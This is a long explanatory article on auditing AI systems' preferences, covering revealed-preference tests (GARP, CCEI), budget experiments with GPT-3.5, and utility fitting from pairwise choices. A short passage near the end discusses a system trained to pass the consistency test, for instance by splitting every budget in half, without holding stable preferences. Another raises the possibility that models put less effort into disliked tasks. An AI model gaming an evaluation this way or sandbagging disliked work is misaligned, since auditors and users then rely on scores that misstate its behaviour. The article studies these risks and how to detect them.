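Suppose the system had instead picked (2, 6) on the first day and (6, 2) on the second. Each bundle would have cost 14 credits on the other day, which is over the 10-credit budget, so these choices pass GARP. They fit a function that gives each bundle the smaller of 2C + S and C + 2S, where C and S are the amounts of coding and review, but they also fit many other functions. If both tasks cost 1 credit on a third day, GARP allows any split of the 10 credits that includes some of each task. The auditor therefore learns almost nothing from the pass about the exchange rate between coding and review.

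The fitted function may also be unrelated to how the system chooses. A program that always spends half its budget on each task passes every GARP test, because its choices maximise C × S. A program that spends everything on coding also passes, even if its user badly needs a security review. Andrews argues, about evaluation in general, that a model can have perfectly coherent preferences that are also terrible.

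### Scoring the size of a violation

A single violation is enough to fail GARP, and Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) remark in *Ever since Ellsberg* that rich data on individuals almost always contain some. Researchers therefore also report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, they count a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a share e of what the system spent that day. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains.

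In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 credits, so the contradiction remains for any e above 0.8. At e = 0.8, the choices show only that each bundle is at least as good as the other, which is true if they are equally good, so the CCEI is 0.8. One utility function that fits at this level is the smaller of 2C + S and C + 2S. It gives both chosen bundles a value of 8, and no bundle that cost 8 credits or less on either day is worth more. A system with this utility function could have made both choices if it wasted up to 20% of its budget.

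A system's CCEI depends on the worst contradiction among its choices. If the system answers 24 questions consistently and misreads the prices in one, that answer can lower the score from 1 to 0.8. An auditor who sees a low score should repeat the questions that produced it before drawing any conclusion about preferences.

Andrews points out that the CCEI can also miss a violation completely. Suppose the system picks (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), when (0, 10) would have cost the same 10 credits. At prices (1, 1), it then picks (0, 10), when (4, 2) would have cost only 6. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1, because the first comparison is an exact tie and no longer counts once e falls below 1. Andrews shows that this problem almost never occurs if the auditor draws prices at random from a continuous range, the system spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that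 day's prices and budget. Rounding prices to whole credits can reintroduce ties, and asking all the questions in one conversation may let earlier answers influence later ones.

### Could the test have caught an inconsistent system?

An auditor can expose inconsistent choices only if the budget lines cross. Suppose the auditor keeps the prices at (2, 1) and offers 10 credits on the first day and 20 on the second. A system that spends its full budget each day could afford the first day's bundle on the second day, but not the second day's bundle on the first. Any such system passes, whatever bundles it chooses.

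Two questions are a weak test even when the budget lines cross. Suppose a system picks a random point on each budget line at the earlier prices, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its first bundle is affordable on the second day only if it contains at least 3⅓ of the possible 5 units of coding, which happens a third of the time. Likewise, its second bundle is affordable on the first day only if it contains at least 3⅓ units of review. The choices contradict each other only if both conditions hold, which has a probability of 1/9. A system with no preferences therefore passes about 89% of the time.

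The economist Stephen Bronars proposed this kind of random chooser as a benchmark in 1987. The auditor simulates many of them on the planned budgets, and the share that fails is the test's power against random choice. This power rises quickly with the number of questions, because 25 choices contain 300 pairs that might conflict. In the main experiment on language models, which had 25 questions per run, 99.9% of the simulated random choosers violated GARP.

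If a system passes a test with high power against random choice, the auditor can reject only the hypothesis that it chooses at random. Mild inconsistencies are much harder to detect. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who makes ten consistent purchases to a student who passes a short multiple-choice exam by guessing. They prove that with enough randomly drawn budgets, the test will with high probability detect any departure from consistent preferences above a chosen size.

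The proof by Gauthier and colleagues assumes that small changes in price cause only small changes in choice, and that the auditor knows a limit on how fast choices can change with price. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model. A system that treats two tasks as perfect substitutes switches all its spending from one to the other at a single price, which breaks the first assumption even though its preferences are consistent. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as establishing what can be learned, not as procedures ready for use.

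### Two tasks or many?

When a test has only two goods, any inconsistency shows up between some pair of choices. With three goods, a system's choices over three days can be inconsistent even though no two of them conflict, so a two-good test can't detect every kind of inconsistency. In the following example, the goods are coding, review and documentation tasks, listed in that order in each bundle, and the budget is 8 credits.

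| Day | Prices | Choice | Cost of (1, 2, 0) | Cost of (0, 1, 2) | Cost of (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4 | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 9 | 8 |

Each day, one of the two bundles the system turns down costs half as much as the one it chooses, and the system can't afford the other. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers the first bundle to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. An auditor who checked only pairs of choices would miss this cycle, even though the CCEI is 0.5.

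Andrews points out that a 2023 budget experiment with the language model GPT-3.5 used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He suggests that richer settings may be more demanding, and notes that it is much easier to collect many answers from a model than from a person.

However, adding tasks weakens the test if the number of questions stays the same. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two budgets in which 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP with two goods, and about 95% with three. They prove that the share of choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying across goods. A contradiction requires at least one bundle that concentrates spending on goods that are relatively cheap under another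 budget, and with many goods, most possible bundles spread spending too thinly for that. The alternative designs they examined slow the test's loss of power but don't stop it.

An auditor who wants to test twenty tasks at once should therefore ask many more than 25 questions, and should first run Bronars's simulation on the exact list of budgets. If most random choosers pass, the audit isn't worth running.

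### The 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of a language model. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time, to act as a human decision maker. In each question, it divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 questions, and they did 100 runs for each pair of goods. They also gave the same tasks to 347 people.

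Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain had no violation. But the scores fell sharply in two variations. In one, the prompt gave the price as points per unit instead of units per point, which leaves the available bundles unchanged. In the other, the model picked from 11 listed bundles. The table shows the average CCEI.

| Domain | People, standard format | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
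|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also dropped in the variations, but by less. Part of the drop with 11 options could come from the limited menu, because a consistent chooser may violate GARP if its favourite bundle isn't listed. That can't explain the drop when the prices were reworded, since the budgets stayed the same. A certificate based on the standard format would have held for that format but not for the same budgets with reworded prices.

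Chen and colleagues also estimated the preferences behind the choices, using functions with a weight for the first good and a CES-style curvature parameter, ρ. People's weights ranged from 0.513 for money today to 0.735 for money for themselves, and their values of ρ from 0.330 to 0.981. GPT apparently traded off its own money against a stranger's much as it traded off meat against tomatoes. Its weights were all between 0.501 and 0.512, and its values of ρ between 0.466 and 0.520.

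A rule that ignores what the goods are would produce nearly the same estimates. Suppose a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, and a program divides its points in the ratio of those two numbers. It spends 66.7 points on meat and 33.3 on tomatoes, and gets four times as much meat as tomatoes. A chooser with a weight of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.5 would make the same choices at any prices, so the program would pass GARP perfectly. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 followed such a rule, but an auditor can easily check a system for it by replacing one of the goods with something worthless. If the choices stay the same, they depend on the numbers in the prompt and aren't evidence of how the system values the goods.

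### Moral questions, assigned roles and newer models

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the test to moral views. Seror gave 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, each with an answer from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked one of 100 listed combinations of answers, all of which satisfied a linear constraint that worked like a budget. Unlike prices in an ordinary budget, the weights in this constraint could be negative, because the highest answer to a moral question isn't always the best one. Seror listed the options because models often make arithmetic mistakes when they have to satisfy a constraint themselves.

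The lists might leave out a model's preferred answer, so Seror didn't require a perfect score. He compared each model's consistency with that of simulated random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the simulations. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have reached that level, so some of the models probably do choose with some consistency. But the other 32 did not reach it, and Seror acknowledges that the models don't satisfy GARP strictly. He also notes that every provider had at least one model among the seven, though a provider with several models has several chances of reaching that level by luck.

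In *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025), OpenAI's o1-mini divided 100 points between two products while playing different roles. Its average CCEI was 0.916 without a special role, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialisation makes a model less rational.

The results don't support such a broad conclusion. The agent without a role had 99 violations in 100 runs, so it wasn't consistent either. Wen also gives 0.873 as the score of Chen's GPT model, although Chen and colleagues report at least 0.997 for their standard format. A CCEI of 0.127 is also very low. A system would score 0.125 if it spent everything on the more expensive of two goods, at prices of 8 to 1 on one day and 1 to 8 on the next. Before blaming the role, an auditor should check whether the model misread which good was cheaper.

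The budget tests of language models that Andrews cites all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Work from 2026 has mostly tested consistency in other ways. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six checks to models' choices between investment portfolios, including whether they prefer more to less and whether adding an irrelevant option changes their choice. The models' choices were coherent with respect to economic content but less stable when economically irrelevant features changed. Rewording the prices in Chen's experiment had a similar effect. Andrews also describes a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, a theory of choice under risk. Models that used more reasoning tokens (text they generate before answering) complied with the axioms substantially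 better.

Numerical answers can also fail to fit a single set of preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues measured how far the answers were from the best-fitting consistent utility function, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. The judgments were about a person's preferences, so the result doesn't show that the models' own choices are inconsistent. The result matters most for agents that buy things on a user's behalf.

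### Testing without an answer key

Most evaluations of AI systems compare the system's answers with correct ones. Andrews proposes using GARP and similar axioms where no one knows the correct answer. The evaluator generates budget problems, records the model's choices and reports 1 − CCEI as a penalty, so no human has to judge the answers. Andrews describes similar tests for probability estimates and for investments under uncertainty.

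The reason to test for GARP is Afriat's theorem, which shows that a model's answers satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function fits them. Many benchmarks check only some consistency rules, so a model that passes might still break a rule that was left out. A model that satisfies GARP can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same answers. But this guarantee covers only those answers, and the model's next answer could contradict them.

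Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since a model playing a retiree need not have the same preferences as a model playing a student. He would also describe the same budget in several ways and count contradictory choices across the descriptions as violations. GPT-3.5 would probably have done worse on such a mixed test than in the standard format alone. The certificate should then specify the role and the range of wordings it covers.

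### Is a budget in a prompt a real constraint?

A shopper who spends $10 on coffee can no longer spend it on sugar, but GPT-3.5 gave up nothing when it put 60 of its 100 points into meat, and it never received the meat. Its answers may describe what it expects a human decision maker to do, which is what the prompt asked for. If customers will use the system for advice on how to spend a budget, advice about a hypothetical budget is what the auditor needs to test. But if the certificate is about how the system divides its own effort, its choices about a hypothetical budget are weak evidence.

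A language model can also exceed a stated budget. With 10 credits and prices of 2 and 1, it may answer (5, 2), which costs 12. Afriat's theorem gives no rule for handling such an answer. If the auditor discards it, the remaining answers may look more consistent than the system is. If the auditor counts it as a choice from a budget of 12, the auditor is assuming that the system knew it was spending 12. The auditor can avoid the problem by asking the system to divide points between the goods and then calculating the amounts. Offering a list of options also avoids it, but the list may leave out the best bundle.

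If an agent does real work, the auditor can impose a real limit, such as 5,000 words of output to divide between writing modules and reviewing them. The auditor can make each review use more of those words by requiring a longer written justification for each module reviewed. The agent then has to give up some coding to do more review, and the auditor can record how much of each it finished. Output length seems to affect some models' choices. Wang and colleagues found that models choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task is tedious than when it is creative.

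A limit counts as a budget only if the agent knows about it. Wang and colleagues cut off some answers after 300 tokens (pieces of text) to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose, so the cutoff couldn't affect their choices. An agent that knows the limit may still misjudge how long a task will take and run out of words before the review. Its finished work would then violate GARP because of bad planning, even if its preferences were consistent. Asking the agent for a plan before it starts would help the auditor distinguish bad planning from inconsistent preferences.

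### Training a system to pass

Andrews suggests that developers could also use the penalty 1 − CCEI in training to make models more consistent. Consistent training examples are easy to produce. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) made choice records for 50,000 artificial consumers by drawing random purchases and keeping only those that didn't create a GARP violation with the earlier ones. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, on these records, then had it predict the purchases of 154 real people. The average error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices, although only 20 of the people satisfied GARP.

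Chronos-2 predicts other people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would make a language model's own choices consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev also have doubts about Andrews's penalty, citing evidence that the CCEI is very sensitive to experimental design and warning that adding the penalty could affect training in unexpected ways.

If a developer trains a system to pass the test, a pass still supports the claim that the system's choices among budgets of this kind are consistent, but it is much weaker evidence that the system has stable preferences that will also show up in its other work. Suppose half of all systems have such preferences and pass the test 95% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time. A system that passes then has about a 90% chance of having stable preferences. If training on the test format raises the pass rate of systems without such preferences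 from 10% to 90%, that chance falls to about 51%, barely above the 50% chance before the test.

Training could also reward a system for splitting every budget in half, which gives a penalty of zero and may be easier to learn than stable preferences about the tasks. An auditor can guard against this by using wordings, tasks and price ranges that the developer hasn't seen, and by checking whether the choices change when one task becomes useless to the user.

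## What have comparisons shown about language models' preferences?

Most research on language models' preferences uses comparisons instead of budgets. Researchers ask a model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a utility function to the answers. Because a language model answers partly at random, researchers can also record how often it picks each option. If they make an assumption about the randomness, they can use these frequencies to infer exchange rates, which they can't get from a ranking alone.

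### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this six-step method to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

1. The researchers write 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. They show a model two of these outcomes and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B".
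3. They ask each question ten times, swap the two options, and ask again. The share of answers in favour of an outcome, averaged over both orders, estimates the probability that the model prefers it.
4. They fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment.
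5. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about cheaply. After each round, the researchers therefore choose new pairs whose estimated means are close and which they have compared with few other outcomes, and fit the model again.
6. They check how well the fitted utilities predict comparisons that they left out of the fit.

In the Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing x over y is

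P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If coding has a mean of 1, security review has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the system picks coding with probability Φ(1), or 84%. The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative that gives each option a score θ and sets the odds of choosing x over y at e^(θ_x − θ_y).

Swapping the order of the outcomes in step 3 matters most when the comparison is close. In close comparisons, GPT-4o often picked A whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked B. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out comparisons. They conclude that models forced to choose express indifference by picking the same letter each time. The bias could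 also hide a weak preference, because a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent even if it slightly favours one outcome.

### Larger models looked more consistent

Three measures improved with the size or capability of the model. Larger models chose more decisively and answered more consistently across variations of a question. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, which means having a preference between any two outcomes. Larger models' preferences were also more transitive. Among random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a system that answers at random. Utilities fitted to larger models' choices also predicted held-out choices more accurately.

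The low rate of cycles depends partly on the list of outcomes, which runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. A system with only rough preferences would seldom produce a cycle among outcomes that differ so much. A list of twenty similar programming tasks would be a harder test.

The accuracy measure also checks only whether the fit orders each pair of outcomes correctly. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each held-out frequency to the outcome that the model picked more often, so a prediction counts as right if it favors the same outcome. A fit that overstated every large difference in utility tenfold could score just as well. High accuracy therefore supports the ranking, but the exchange rates need separate evidence.

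### Why exchange rates depend on the noise

Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates between goods using outcomes that name an amount N of some good, such as a number of lives saved in a country. They fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to each good's utilities, dropped goods that fitted badly, and looked for amounts of two goods with equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

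If a system prefers one security review to 10 pages of documentation, but prefers 100 pages to the review, its ranking shows only that the review is worth between 10 and 100 pages to it. How often it makes each choice narrows that range. Suppose the system picks the review over 10 pages 84.1% of the time, and 100 pages over the review 97.7% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed and the same size in both comparisons, the gaps in utility are 1 and 2 units. On a logarithmic scale, the review is therefore a third of the way from 10 to 100 pages, at 10^(4/3), or about 21.5 pages.

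Other assumptions about the noise fit the same two frequencies exactly and give different answers.

| Assumed noise | Pages worth one review |
|---|---|
| Normal, equal in both comparisons | 21.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | 20.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, with 4% of answers decided by a coin flip | 17.1 |
| Normal, three times as large when the option is 100 pages | 13.9 |

The auditor can avoid most of this uncertainty by bisecting on the number of pages until the system picks each option half the time. Under all four noise models, the utilities are equal at that point. Mazeika and colleagues' rate for GPT-4o could be checked the same way, by asking the model to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life.

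Statements such as "a review is worth twice as much as the documentation" depend more heavily on the noise model, because they compare sizes of utility. An auditor can check those sizes with lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, and the two were closer in larger models. This is some evidence that the noise model's scale is meaningful, since stretching part of the scale would usually break the agreement.

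### The same outcomes in another context

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini survive superficial changes to the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long logs of software work. The utilities remained highly correlated with the originals. However, none of these changes altered what the model was asked to do.

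In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of outcomes. They asked each model directly, and also had it choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes ten times in each order under all five conditions, making 122,500 choices in total.

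The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes, averaged across models, changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events such as nuclear war kept their ranks, while outcomes about human lives, animals and the AI itself moved more. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

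Exchange rates changed more than the rankings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. These factors overstate the effect somewhat, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if nothing had changed, and a ratio becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is near zero. Rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts.

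The logarithmic curve in *Utility Engineering* shows how exchange rates can change so much while utilities stay highly correlated. If a, the coefficient on log quantity, is 0.25 for two goods, and a new context raises the utility of one by 0.5 on a scale from about −3 to 3, the exchange rate changes by a factor of e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. A shift of that size in a few outcomes would barely change a correlation across hundreds.

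Random variation can't easily explain the context effects. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests that compared contexts, 10% of those that compared paraphrased questions, and 5% of those that compared temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

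More capable models were still sensitive to context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive in both experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. A model can therefore become more consistent within one context, as Mazeika and colleagues found, without becoming more consistent between contexts. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. An auditor doesn't need to settle this question to certify the model's choices in a given context.

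### One ranking or several?

Even in a single context, the frequencies may combine several rankings. Imagine a system that follows one of these two, best outcome first, in each conversation:

- **First ranking:** 1,000 pages of documentation, 100 pages, 10 pages, one security review, 1 page.
- **Second ranking:** 1,000 pages, one security review, 100 pages, 10 pages, 1 page.

Both are consistent. A review is worth between 1 and 10 pages in the first and between 100 and 1,000 in the second. If the system uses each in half of its conversations, an auditor who pools the answers finds that the system always prefers the review to 1 page, prefers it to 10 or 100 pages half the time, and never prefers it to 1,000 pages. This pattern is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so a single curve fitted to the answers would put the review's value at √(10 × 100), or about 32 pages. That rate is wrong in every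 conversation, because the system would give up a review for 10 pages in half of them and refuse 100 pages in the other half.

A system that was indifferent between the review and either 10 or 100 pages would give the same frequencies for those two questions as the system with two rankings. The auditor can distinguish them by asking both questions in one conversation. The system with two rankings picks the pages both times or the review both times, while an indifferent system that answers each question independently picks the pages once and the review once in about half of conversations. The first answer may influence the second, so the auditor should vary the order of the questions.

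Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, with four wordings of the question and each pair shown in both orders. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). In the other two, the models chose the funnier joke and the person a runaway car should hit, a task taken from the Moral Machine, a public experiment.

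Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the answers. If a system picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, then under a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item, it should pick x over z at least as often as it picks x over y, and at least as often as it picks y over z. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than chance would explain, and the violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

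This test doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. For example, a system with means of 2 for coding, 1 for review and 0 for documentation, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, picks review over documentation 92% of the time but coding over documentation only 74% of the time. It violates the condition even though its means give a single ranking.

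A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence, because the Thurstonian model rules cycles out: the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Mixing three consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. If a system ranks its tasks coding–review–documentation, review–documentation–coding and documentation–coding–review in a third of conversations each, it prefers coding to review, review to documentation, and documentation to coding, each by two to one.

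Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. In the mixture, the system first draws ranking k with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then decides by a coin flip, and otherwise it follows the scores of that ranking:

P(i over j in ranking k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × e^(θ_ik) / (e^(θ_ik) + e^(θ_jk)).

The effective number of rankings summarises the weights. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally.

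| Task | Models with more than one ranking | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 6 of 7 | 4.89 |
| Jokes | 5 of 7 | 3.49 |
| City populations | 4 of 7 | 4.86 |
| Half-lives | 4 of 7 | 4.48 |

To check whether the extra rankings merely overfit the data, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

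A model can have more than one ranking because it is confused about a fact, rather than because its values compete. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one, though cities have only one correct order by population. For moral dilemmas, people's answers in the original experiment also split, with 59% of the weight on a ranking that favors protecting the vulnerable and 26% on one that favors protecting people of high status. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the one that favors the vulnerable.

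Mixtures don't explain all the violations, either. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices showed significant violations even though their fit needed only one ranking. The method also can't distinguish a mixture from noise that affects several items together, and in tests on artificial data it was less reliable with five rankings. Because the fits pool four wordings and both orders, some of the rankings may belong to particular wordings. If so, an auditor could predict from the wording which ranking applies.

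### Adding an option that nobody should want

A single utility function should also predict choices among more than two options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested this with portfolios. Twelve language models chose between two portfolios, each described by expected return and standard deviation, and then among the same two and a third with a lower return and more risk than either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. The Thurstonian model allows some change, but very little if the language model hardly ever picks the third option.

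The odds often changed a lot. The paper scores their stability from 0 to 1, and a score of I means that the odds changed by a factor of 2/I − 1. The average score was 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's score corresponds to a factor of about 15, which would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 60 to 1, or reverse them to about 1 to 4. The researchers estimated the odds for the OpenAI and Anthropic models from a limited number of answers, and sampling error alone lowers those scores. They read the open-weight models' probabilities directly, so sampling error doesn't affect Gemma's score.

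The best stability score, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, may mostly reflect weak preferences. With the risk term held fixed, an extra percentage point of return multiplied that model's odds of choosing a portfolio by only 1.04, compared with 4.4 for Gemma 4 31B. When the researchers trained three copies of Llama to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly strong preferences, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. An auditor should therefore report the strength of a model's preferences alongside any stability score.

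The order of the models' preferences was much more stable than their strength. Choices among three portfolios were consistent in 86% to 100% of the cases the test could score. All twelve models were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. According to the fitted utility functions, the least risk-averse model would trade a portfolio with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation for one with a 30% standard deviation if the return rose to 11.7%. The most risk-averse model would require a return of 18.4%.

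Because of menu effects, a certificate based on comparisons doesn't automatically cover choice queries. If customers will let the system pick from a long list of tasks, the auditor should test it on lists of that length that include options no one would want.

### Do these choices predict behaviour?

In most of these experiments, the model's answer had no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, though the scenarios were still hypothetical. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

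The experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to real work because the models had to do what they chose, including agentic tasks. All 20 models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, including a strong dislike of some kinds of work, such as real estate. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that models work less hard on tasks they like less, but a test of choices alone can't establish this.

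So far, there is only weak evidence that models' preferences affect their effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured models' utilities from pairwise choices, then offered high- and low-utility outcomes as incentives. It reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. It also describes a 2026 study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A certificate that a model prefers coding to review is therefore poor evidence that it takes more care when coding.

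*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferences from standard questions with their play in games where several goals compete and the result depends on other players. Here too, the preferences did not consistently account for the models' behaviour. Estimating preferences together with decision errors predicted new play better than assuming that the models plan optimally, and estimates from one game helped somewhat to predict play in others. Poor planning may therefore explain part of the mismatch between preferences and play. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour in agentic work could estimate both preferences and decision errors from records of that work.

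Observed behaviour can be hard to interpret too. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let Claude models move between rooms that contained letters on different themes, and in some conditions attached coins as rewards or costs. A model that follows the coins may be maximising its score, in which case its movements don't show how it values the letters. The paper responds that the models reacted differently from one another, which they wouldn't have done if they had all been maximising coins.

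### What a certificate from comparisons has to name

A usable certificate might read: "In comparisons among these 50 outcomes, this version of the model valued one security review at 18 to 25 pages of documentation. We asked in English, with each pair in both orders, while the model was planning software releases. The estimate assumes normally distributed noise and a single ranking." Each part of that statement rules out one way a customer could misread the number.

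**Prompt.** The language of the question affects exchange rates even where it hardly affects rankings. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money a user should accept for an inconvenience. With two exceptions, switching from English to another language raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. Asking the models to reason step by step also changed their decisions substantially. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features such as a view, and found that stating prices in US instead of Hong Kong dollars made some estimates more extreme and others less extreme.

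Certification is still possible when context affects a model's preferences, because an auditor can measure systematic effects. For example, in the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, all five models shifted towards countries of the Global South when they wrote a video script. *Social Priors* (2026) builds context into its design by varying who benefits from a task: a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. It also lets the model decline and sets the utility of declining to zero, which gives every context the same reference point.

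The auditor can then certify a separate rate for each tested context, or one range that covers them all, but neither claim applies to untested contexts. To extend the claim, the auditor could draw contexts at random from records of real use. If the auditor measures each rate accurately and the rate stays within a range fixed in advance in all of 59 contexts drawn this way, the auditor can be 95% confident that it stays within that range in at least 95% of the contexts in those records.

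**Noise model.** The certificate should state how the auditor turned frequencies into utilities, how many answers each frequency is based on, and whether a mixture of rankings fitted better. With ten answers in each order, the estimate of a true 50% frequency has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If a mixture fits better, the certificate should give the rate for each ranking and its share of conversations, since each user encounters only one ranking at a time.

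The choice of outcomes affects both the estimated utilities and the apparent rate of cycles, because the fit uses all the comparisons together. The same system will appear more consistent if an auditor tests a few widely separated outcomes than if they test many similar ones.

Developers can deliberately and quickly change a model's exchange rates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training Llama 3.1 8B towards risk aversion levels of 0.0001 and 0.0045. The trained models' choices on new menus gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456, and each training run took less than three hours. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons from 73.2% to 90.6%. An auditor therefore has to repeat the comparisons whenever the developer updates the model.

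## Can a short test certify that a system's goals match stated ones?

Sometimes the auditor already knows which trade-offs the system should make, for example because the developer has published them. The auditor then only has to check whether the system's exchange rates match the stated ones, not measure them from scratch as researchers have done with language models. Checking can take far fewer questions than measuring, because the auditor can design every question to test the stated rates. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this check to a driving test, because the same short list of questions should work for any system.

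### A bracket around one exchange rate

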